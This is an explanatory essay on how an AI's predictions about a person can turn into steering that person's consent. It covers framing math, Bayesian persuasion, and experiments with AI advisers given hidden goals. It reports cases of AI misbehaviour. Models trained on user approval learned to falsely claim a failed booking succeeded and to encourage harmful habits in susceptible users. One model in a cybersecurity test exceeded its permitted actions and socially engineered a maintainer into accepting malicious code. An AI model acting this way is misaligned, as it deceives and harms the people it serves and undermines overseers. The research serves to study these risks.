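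Researchers can't check these predictions directly with the patients they are for, because those patients can't answer. They instead ask competent people about imagined illnesses, but people may feel differently when they are really ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model trained on what someone wrote at 60 may be wrong about what they want at 70, and so may a relative or a form they signed ten years earlier.

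### People who can answer

Jardas and colleagues' most important reply is that using a predictor can't take a decision away from someone who is unable to make it. This reply holds for an unconscious patient but not for Ruth, who is sitting in the surgeon's office and can decide for herself. They also imagine a game show in which your spouse wins a million dollars by guessing which treatments you would want. They argue that you would want her to use whatever method gives the right answers. This is plausible only because the rules don't let her ask you.

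What doctors may do for the man who fears needles depends on whether he can answer, even though a prediction of his values could be equally accurate either way. While he is unconscious, they may reasonably give him the drug that fits his deeper values. If he is awake and competent and refuses the needle, they may try to calm him, explain the risks or look for a tablet, but they may not inject him on the basis of a model's prediction that he doesn't endorse his fear.

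Some people fall between these two cases because they could answer, but not in time, like the stranger approaching the bridge. Holding him back is justified partly because it is brief and leaves the decision with him once he understands the danger. The same reasons could justify an assistant cancelling a suspicious payment from Ana's account at three in the morning, as long as it told her when she woke up and she could still send the money. They wouldn't justify locking up her savings for a year.

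Prediction can also make asking easier. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the personalised predictor fill in a patient's advance directive, the document that records her wishes about future treatment, while she can still correct and approve it. Decades of campaigns have persuaded relatively few people to write one, perhaps because a blank form about one's own death is hard to face. A draft might be easier, and once the patient has approved it, the decision is hers. But she may approve whatever the model has written, as people often do with permission prompts, and then the draft would determine her recorded wishes more than she does.

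The redundancy argument does hold for predicted refusals. If the assistant expects Ana to say no to the deposit, it needs no permission to leave her savings where they are. It may occasionally be wrong, and Ana would then miss out on some interest she could have earned if it had asked, but it would not have done anything with her money without her agreement.

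## How does predicting a choice turn into steering it?

An assistant that predicts Ana will refuse the deposit can leave her savings alone or look for a way of asking that gets her to agree. The second option is steering, which means selecting what a person sees or hears because of the choice it is expected to produce. To steer Ana, the assistant needs to predict how she would answer different ways of asking, and it needs control over which one she gets. A system with both abilities can get far more agreement without saying anything false, and training can produce this effect in systems that nobody designed to persuade.

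### The babysitter's problem

In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar imagines babysitting a child you know very well. You can predict from experience what he will notice, feel and ask for in different settings, even when they differ only in how you behave. Suppose he will say he wants to go to bed if you ask after a story, but to stay up if you ask while his trains are still on the floor. You want to respect his wishes, so you decide to put him to bed only if he says he wants to go. This rule hardly restricts you, because you can meet it on any evening by choosing when to ask.

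Stricter rules have the same weakness. A babysitter could require the child to say yes twice, or to look happy about it, but she also knows which settings lead to those responses. Kumar argues that someone with a lot of power over another person can manipulate any test of whether they are respecting that person's wishes, and may do so inadvertently. Most familiar abuses of consent involve selfish people, but Kumar sets selfishness aside. Even a loving babysitter has to choose when to ask, and she knows what the child will say at each moment.

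The problem comes from combining prediction with control. If the child's parents had fixed the time for the question, or if the babysitter tossed a coin to choose it, the babysitter's knowledge would not affect the answer. Kumar also thinks consent takes more than a single round of asking and agreeing, because people need room to change their minds and notice things they missed at first. That room makes steering harder, since the answer then has to hold in settings the babysitter didn't choose.

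### Picking the right question

A simple calculation shows how much control over the question can increase the chance of a yes. If a person would agree to a proposal under 30 per cent of its possible framings, someone who picks a framing blindly gets a yes 30 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the framings are independent, so her answer under one doesn't help predict her answer under another.

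Now give the asker five framings and a perfect forecast for each. The asker fails only if she would refuse under all five, so the chance of a yes is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

With ten framings, it is about 97 per cent. Her dispositions have not changed, and none of the framings has to contain a lie.

Real forecasts are often wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of framings would get a yes, and a forecaster correctly marks 72 per cent of those as promising and correctly rejects 72 per cent of the rest. The forecaster marks 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 41.2 per cent of all framings, and 0.216 / 0.412 ≈ 52 per cent of the marked ones would get a yes. With five framings, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one is marked. If none is, the asker has to use a rejected framing, which works 14 per cent of the time. The overall chance of a yes is about 50 per cent.

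| Accuracy of the forecasts | Five framings | Ten framings | Unlimited framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 72% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| Perfect | 83% | 97% | 100% |

If a forecaster is inaccurate and can only sort framings into promising and unpromising, having more framings to choose from soon stops helping. A forecaster who could also rank the promising ones would do better.

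This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which is unrealistic because two wordings of one request share most of their content. At the opposite extreme, 30 people in 100 would agree under every framing and the other 70 under none. A blind asker and a perfect forecaster would then both get 30 per cent agreement, because people with settled views can't be steered by the choice of framing. If half the people had settled views and the other half responded independently to each framing, a perfect forecaster with five framings would get about 57 per cent.

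Nearly settled views offer less protection. Someone who would agree under only 2 per cent of framings would say yes 18 per cent of the time to a perfect forecaster choosing from ten independent framings, and 87 per cent of the time to one choosing from a hundred. A language model can write a hundred versions of a request in minutes, although they would be far from independent. The third premise of the steering argument, that almost any proposal can be put in a way that gets a yes, therefore depends on how many people have settled views and about what. Experiments with AI advisers can help to measure this.

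Steering also makes a yes less informative. When the assistant asked Ana without choosing among framings, her yes raised the probability that she wanted to move her savings from 90 to 98 per cent. Suppose now that she would agree under 95 per cent of independent framings if she wants the move and under 20 per cent if she doesn't, and let the assistant choose the best of five with perfect foresight. If she wants the move, she will almost certainly agree. If she doesn't, she will still agree with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. Her yes then raises the probability only to

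0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.67) ≈ 0.93.

With ten framings, it is 0.91, so the assistant learns almost nothing by asking her. To learn from her answer, an assistant could use the same forecasts to find the framing under which her answer depends most on what she wants.

### Steering a perfectly rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that steering can work even on someone who reasons perfectly, not just on people who respond to irrelevant details such as trains on the floor.

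In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the chance is at least 50 per cent. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full results. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that he designed it to get a conviction.

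If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation removes all doubt, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30 per cent of defendants. His best option is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. The chance that an implicated defendant is guilty is exactly 50 per cent, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

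The prosecutor has told no lies and the judge has reasoned correctly. Yet the judge reaches the right verdict in only 70 cases, by convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so the investigation the prosecutor chose did not improve her accuracy, though a thorough one would have.

An assistant could treat Ana in the same way. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the deposit suits her and will accept it once she thinks the chance is at least 50 per cent. The assistant can choose a check of her spending that passes every suitable case and three in seven of the unsuitable ones. If it reports the result honestly, she will say yes 60 per cent of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that such opportunities are common. Roughly, they exist whenever a person wouldn't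 already do what the persuader wants and a slight change in her beliefs wouldn't alter her decision.

But rationality limits how often evidence can get Ana to say yes. Let p be the probability she first gives to the deposit suiting her, and t the probability at which she says yes. A rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to her starting belief, so she can't say yes more often than p/t. In the example, that is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. If she had to be 90 per cent sure, the limit would be 33 per cent. If she started at 1 per cent and said yes at 50 per cent, it would be 2 per cent. Honest evidence is therefore unlikely to get a rational person to accept something she first thought very unlikely to suit her, so the steering argument holds only if people also respond to things that aren't evidence.

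### Practising on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a learned model of human choices could be used to steer real people. They first fitted a neural network to records of people doing a simple task. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to push the network towards particular choices. The adversary trained only on the network, so people didn't have to take part in thousands of failed attempts. They then tested it on new volunteers.

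In the first of three tasks, people chose repeatedly between two squares, either of which might pay a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay, but over the session it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It was meant to make people prefer one particular square. The 157 volunteers chose that square 70 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent one might expect with equal rewards. The adversary tended to place the other square's rewards on turns when the model predicted that the person wouldn't choose it, so people rarely found them.

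Training the adversary against a model fitted to human data made it more effective. When Dezfouli and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm and then tested it on the human model, that model chose the favoured square only 58 per cent of the time.

The second task required people to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and couldn't see how any particular person was responding. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but it shows that a forecast about people in general can be enough to steer individuals.

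The third task was an investment game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could pass some to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever she passed, and the trustee could return any share of the total. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments to win people's trust and then cut them sharply. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, reduced the gap between them. The technique can therefore serve a fair goal or a selfish one, depending on what its designers reward.

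Nobody had settled views about these choices, since the volunteers had no reason to care which square they picked. The steering was also weaker on real people than the simulations suggested, at 70 per cent in the first task compared with 76 per cent for the model.

A later competition used the same two-square task with 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry that got people to choose the favoured square 69.8 per cent of the time, more than any other entry. It used the idea that people like regular patterns rather than a model fitted to data. Its effect varied widely from person to person, and it made people worse off. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the squares found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6.

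The competition's organisers instead conclude, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), that quantitative models of choice were the most successful way to shape behaviour. The entry based on patterns may have succeeded partly because it could react to each participant's choices, whereas many of its competitors had to fix their rewards in advance. Either way, its success suggests that a steerer may not need a detailed model of each person if it can watch what she does and respond.

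### Steering that nobody intended

Dezfouli and colleagues deliberately built an adversary, but ordinary training can also reward steering. People who rate answers to train language models may prefer answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when this preference makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to endorse a user's false belief.

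One of the methods they study is closely related to choosing among framings. A language model writes N answers, a second model predicts how highly people would rate each, and the user sees only the best. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of possible answers that score no higher than this one. Shapira and colleagues prove that selection changes the rate of endorsement by

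N × Cov(A, Uᴺ⁻¹),

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If 30 per cent of answers endorse the belief and these always score highest, choosing the best of five raises the rate to 1 − 0.7⁵, which is 83 per cent again. If scores have nothing to do with agreement, the rate stays at 30 per cent. In general it rises when endorsing answers are over-represented among the top scores. A model that would almost never endorse the false belief has little to amplify, much as a person with settled views is hard to steer.

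Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for training that shifts a model towards high-scoring answers. In their computer experiments, agreement often received higher ratings, and this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried. Selecting for approval is enough to cause this, even if nobody wants users to hold false beliefs.

Training on users' own approval can go further. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one set of conversations, only 2 per cent of users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged the habit in them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

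In another set, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used another AI to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Mixing in standard safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, and common tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect it.

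The users in these experiments were all language models, so the results show what behavior training can reward but not how often real people would reward it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that current training methods may inadvertently reward manipulation. But it describes the evidence on tailoring messages to individuals as mixed, with some studies finding that it makes messages about 3 percentage points more persuasive and others finding little or no gain.

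### Preferences that the AI can change

So far the AI has influenced the person's answers, beliefs or ratings, while her preferences have stayed the same. An AI that interacts with someone for months may also change what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. These methods represent preferences as a reward function, which scores each of the AI's actions by how much the person likes it. Carroll and colleagues let this function change with the person's state of mind.

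In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, then showing him conspiracy theories for H steps scores

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

which is positive once H is at least 3. An AI trained to maximise Bob's satisfaction at each moment over three or more steps will therefore convert him. Bob ends up content, and every score he gives along the way is sincere.

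Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which the AI can cause one irreversible change in what a person wants. If the changed person would be even slightly more satisfied in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead does best by causing the change, because any initial dissatisfaction matters less as the planning period gets longer.

Making the AI plan over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets attention immediately, while the damage to users' trust appears later. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored recommendation systems that plan over longer periods.

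They also compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count when a person changes.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | Converting him pays after a few steps |
| Bob at the end | Converting him pays immediately |
| Bob at the start | The AI preserves his first preferences, even bad ones |
| Bob as he would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help him to develop any better than that |
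| Bob at each moment, but the AI may not affect how he develops | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Bob now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| One version of Bob chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version of Bob, each of whom must be at least as satisfied as he would be with no AI | The only acceptable action may be to do nothing |

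Relying on Bob's original judgement can lead an AI to change people, even though it looks like the safest option. In a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

None of the eight works in every case, and we can't tell from the scores alone which influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers would also fit a man who hates his first week of exercise and then comes to love it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without solving this problem.

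*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting, rather than banning, an AI's influence on a person's preferences. Designers would compare how those preferences develop with the AI against a baseline, and would cap both the total divergence and the largest single shift. An AI tutor could then change a student's interests gradually, up to a limit. The baseline is an estimate of how the person would otherwise have developed, which nobody can observe directly. The paper also acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life.

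### Small nudges in one direction

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems that do what people intend will tend to narrow people's choices, even if the systems are truthful, use no coercion and don't seek power. They reason that AI systems will increasingly be among the causes of people's intentions. An AI that keeps recommending what someone currently likes best may make them like it slightly more, and a person with fewer wishes is easier to satisfy.

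An online summary, also titled *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, describes a simulation of this. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value he puts on each action drifts at random, and an AI recommends the best one while nudging the value he puts on it. Although the nudges are only 1/200 as large as the random changes, over 10,000 steps he comes to choose a single action almost all the time. He also collects much more reward than he would without the AI, so the system succeeds by the usual measure.

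Such small nudges can matter because random changes mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. In a simple random walk with steps of size 1, the typical distance from the start after T steps is √T, which is 100 after 10,000 steps. A nudge of 1/200 per step adds up to 50 over the same period. After 40,000 steps, both distances are 200, and beyond that the total from the nudges is larger.

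A simulation with four actions can't establish that such systems inevitably lead to this narrowing, as Mitelut and colleagues think they do. Real people get bored, argue with recommendations and have friends with different tastes, and any of these might counteract a small nudge. Mitelut and colleagues also suggest that prediction itself could pre-empt human agency, perhaps once a system foresees more than 30 per cent of someone's choices, but that threshold is much too low. In the interview study of digital twins, always guessing the most common answer was right 59 per cent of the time, and people don't lose control of their lives because such guesses are possible. They lose some control only if the predictor also uses its forecasts to decide what they encounter.

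A reader of the summary objected that people value having several good options, so an AI that learned human values properly would learn to preserve those options. The reply was that this value needs separate protection, because human values are flexible and an AI pursuing several goals may sacrifice people's options to its other goals. Bob's case supports the reply. At the start, he wanted the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later came to believe them. An AI that knew this perfectly, but scored its actions by what he wanted at each moment, would still have turned him into a believer, and he would then have lost that wish.

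## How easily are stated preferences steered in practice?

Choosing how to ask a question helps to get a yes only from people whose views aren't settled, so the strength of the steering argument depends on how many such people there are. Psychologists have studied this for half a century and found that people's answers can shift for odd reasons, though later work suggests that the average effect is smaller than it first appeared. The reported effects are much larger in recent experiments with AI advisers, but they are mostly effects on answers that people give minutes after the conversation.

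### Preferences made up on the spot

In 1971 the American psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that two reasonable ways of asking about the same preference can give opposite answers. One bet might offer an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4, and another a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. Most people choose the safer of two such bets. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people ask more for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversal among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. They concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, based partly on what the question draws their attention to.

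Irrelevant numbers can also influence how much people say they would pay. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. They had sensible views about which product was better but very little idea what either was worth to them. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found much weaker effects in similar experiments, so the gap between $56 and $16 is probably near the upper end of the effect an arbitrary number can have.

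People may not notice when somebody swaps their answer for a different one, which researchers call choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. People detected at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained their "choice" by describing features of the wrong face. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried this with a questionnaire on moral issues, using a trick page that reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. Of 160 people, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and about half argued for the opposite of what they had originally marked. A record of what a person said they wanted, even with their own explanation of why, might therefore not show that someone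 had altered the answer.

### The dispute over nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options or changing the incentives much. Preselecting the deposit in Ana's banking app would be a nudge. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size places the average nudged person above about 67 per cent of people who were not nudged.

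Maier, Bartoš and colleagues replied in the same journal that year. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds an effect, so an average of published studies will be too high. After correcting for this bias, they estimated an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 0.14. With an effect of 0.04, the average nudged person is above only 52 per cent of people who weren't nudged.

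Data that include unpublished trials give a figure between these extremes. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained data on all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the behaviour they targeted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

Although the average effect is tiny, Maier and colleagues also found that effects vary a great deal between studies. Some nudges may therefore work well, and someone who can test many will keep those. Still, the dispute is a good reason to be careful with the AI experiments that follow, most of which are new and attract attention partly because their reported effects are large.

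### Fifty analysts and a coin

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people who let an AI agent do their work usually assume they still make the important decisions. The company tested this assumption in a randomised trial, which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* The 50 participants practise causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effect of a policy or treatment.

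Each of them analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. The analysis involved four decisions with no single right answer, which *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists together with the final recommendation.

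| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for existing differences between them | Compare how they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

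Participants worked with Claude Code, which had hidden instructions to argue for one option in each decision. A coin flip determined that option separately for each participant and decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, the agent also had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

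On the four analytical decisions, they went with the agent's side 86 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report the result as a difference. People were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The two figures fit together. Suppose the agent's lean settles a share s of the decisions, and the others would come out the same whichever way it leaned. A coin flip will match half of those others by luck, so agreement is

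s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86.

If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, only about 28 in 100 of these decisions would have been the same whichever way the agent steered.

*Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that participants who had already chosen a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued against it. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them.

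The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, shifting it by only 17 points, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. But the coin flips still predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The lean on the final decision can't explain this, because a 17-point effect means that people follow it only about 58 or 59 per cent of the time. Most of the predictive power must have come through the earlier decisions, which affect the estimated gain and therefore whether it reaches the board's threshold. The 82 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 50 people, but it suggests that an assistant could steer a recommendation indirectly. An assistant trying to get Ana to accept the deposit might never need to recommend it. It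 could persuade her to compare accounts by their one-year return and to count only the spending she had planned, and she would then decide on the deposit herself.

Herdağdelen and colleagues report that participants could mostly say correctly afterwards what they had decided, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Six participants guessed that the study was about the influence of AI, but none suspected that a coin flip was involved.

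### What the trial leaves open

These results are easy to overinterpret. Both options were defensible every time, so people who followed the agent made no mistake, and a busy analyst may prefer not to spend time arguing about a close call. Herdağdelen and colleagues say they can't tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along. We also hope that a good colleague will argue honestly for a reasonable option, and a colleague with a firm opinion might have swayed participants as much as Claude did.

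Wright describes the participants as unconsciously presenting the AI's analysis as their own. The 15 per cent figure can't establish that, because someone asked why they weighted farms by production can give a good reason without saying where they first heard it. The participants were also partly right to believe the recommendation was theirs, since the agent's advice on the recommendation itself had an uncertain effect. But they didn't know that the arguments behind it had been chosen at random.

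They also had some grounds for relying on the agent. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports serious errors of method or code in 55 per cent of analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. Skill at coding is no evidence about which farms should count, though it seems natural to trust an agent on things you can't check when it is right about the things you can.

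The researchers registered their analysis plan, which helps prevent people from picking out flattering results later, but only after the first 17 participants had started. The participants were experts in statistics with no stake in the fictional cooperative. Farmers might have had stronger views about whether a large farm should count for more than a small one.

The trial matters for consent mainly because many professional judgments were open to influence. The agent used no forecasts of how any particular person would respond, and it had only one side to argue for on each decision. The trial doesn't show that an AI can get experts to approve something bad.

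### Advisers with a bad goal

Two other experiments tested that directly. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each person worked through three imaginary situations, each with one good option and three inferior ones. The inferior products included one that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription, and the inferior ways of coping included self-blame.

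Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated a set of options, talked to an AI adviser and then rated the options again. One adviser was neutral and tried to help. A second had the hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. The hidden goal took the form of a score, with 100 points for getting the person to the target option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best one.

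| Decisions | Adviser | Moved to an inferior option | Moved to the best option | Called the adviser helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% |
| Financial | Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% |
| Financial | Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden goal | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% |
| Emotional | Hidden goal and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% |

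In a study by Sabour and colleagues, people moved to an inferior option more often with either of the two misaligned advisers than with the neutral one. The difference was 0.64 to 0.68 in both kinds of decision, measured by Cohen's h, which compares two percentages and for which 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. (The abstract's figures of 35.8 per cent for the neutral financial adviser and 62.3 per cent for the one with a hidden goal don't match the reported effect size, but the figures in the paper's table do.) People with the misaligned advisers also ended up rating the hidden target 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than people with the neutral adviser did, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 lower.

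The final version of the study appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, it found shifts towards inferior options of up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, so the emotional effect looks smaller in this version.

The psychological tactics added almost nothing. In the financial scenarios, they seem to have made the adviser's ulterior motive easier to detect: 28.9 per cent of people who met that adviser mentioned signs of one without being asked, compared with 13.2 per cent for the adviser that had only the hidden goal. An AI apparently doesn't need to be given psychological tactics to steer people, at least when they are choosing imaginary products, can't look anything up and lose no money by following the advice.

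Conversational AI can steer even doctors towards harmful decisions in their own specialty. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians from 42 countries anonymised cases from neurocritical care, in which they all had expertise. Each physician used the same model in two conditions. In one it steered them towards options that a panel of experts judged correct, and in the other towards options the panel judged harmful. Harmful decisions rose from 2 to 49 per cent, and correct ones fell from 83 to 25 per cent. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

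With the adversarial version, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision. That is a lot, but it is fewer than one would expect if all of them had been equally easy to steer. The study had 2,485 targeted decisions, or about five and a half per physician in each condition. If every decision had carried an independent 49 per cent risk, the share of physicians with no harmful decision would have been about

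0.51^5.5 ≈ 2.5 per cent.

The actual share was 35 out of 225, or nearly 16 per cent. Some physicians evidently resisted repeatedly, unless they happened to get cases where resisting was easier.

Of the 190 who made a harmful decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering. No patient was at risk, and a doctor treating a real patient would have colleagues and time to reconsider. But these were expert decisions with a right answer, so not every choice was defensible.

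### Does the persuader need to know you?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that knowing Ana intimately would add surprisingly little to an AI's ability to steer her.

Many of the relevant studies come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. In short text conversations, AI systems were better than human experts at changing people's views. AISI also observed persuasion it hadn't asked for during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. The approval of an open-source project's maintainer was an obstacle to the model's goal, so the model went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer to accept malicious code.

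In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at AISI, studied what gives language models this persuasive power. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and whether it had information about the person it was talking to.

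Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive with extra training for persuasion, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive with the right instructions. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. Personalisation, either by giving the model people's stated views and background or by training it on such data, added about half a percentage point on average.

One form of the extra training is much like the choice among framings. At each turn, the language model wrote a dozen or more possible replies, a second model predicted how persuasive each would be, and the person saw only the one rated highest. This raised persuasion by about two points, several times the gain from personalisation. So prediction contributed to the steering, but the second model mostly predicted what persuades people in general, given the conversation so far. Dezfouli and colleagues'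 adversary also relied on general prediction, since it increased people's errors without seeing any individual's responses.

Personal data probably helped so little for three reasons. Digital twins show that someone's background and past answers give only weak clues to her opinion on a new subject, and a persuader can't exploit differences it can't predict. People also reveal a good deal as they talk. If Ana tells the assistant that she is worried about a broken boiler, the assistant can respond to that without a file on her. And an argument that persuades one reader tends to persuade most others. But the half-point average comes from political questions, and an assistant with years of Ana's messages might gain more from them when the subject is her own savings. All the advisers in Sabour and colleagues' experiment had personality profiles of the participants, so the experiment can't show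 whether the profiles made a difference.

If an AI can steer people mostly by using general knowledge of human behavior, then making Ana harder to predict, for example by keeping her data private, would do little to protect her. The AI could also steer people whose individual choices nobody can forecast. The threat to consent would come mainly from the AI's skill and its control over the conversation, and only slightly from its ability to predict individuals.

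Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* quotes the warning that models optimised this way may increasingly use "misleading or false information". The limit on how often honest evidence can get a rational person to say yes doesn't protect people from this, because it applies only to evidence that is what it appears to be.

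The same article describes a companion experiment on the American presidential election. Between late August and early September 2024, 2,306 US citizens talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him (Lin et al., 2025, *Nature*). In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. The effects were probably smaller in the US partly because Americans had heard about both candidates for years and had settled opinions. Even the larger shifts are far smaller than a chatbot would need to get people to agree to almost anything.

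### Distrust, warnings and expertise

The evidence so far suggests that being sceptical of AI offers little protection against being steered by it. Musso and Kappes (2026) found that people's distrust of AI did not reduce its influence on them. In Anthropic's trial, according to 凤凰网, neither trust in AI nor experience nor education reliably predicted who would resist the agent. Sabour and colleagues did find that people with more trust in AI made somewhat worse financial decisions, but the effect was small and could easily be due to chance.

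It isn't obvious why distrusting an adviser doesn't stop people from being steered. Perhaps they discount the adviser but still remember the argument. In Naito and Shirado's experiments, people similarly gave up a guaranteed dollar because of a prediction, even though they rated its accuracy too low to justify doing so.

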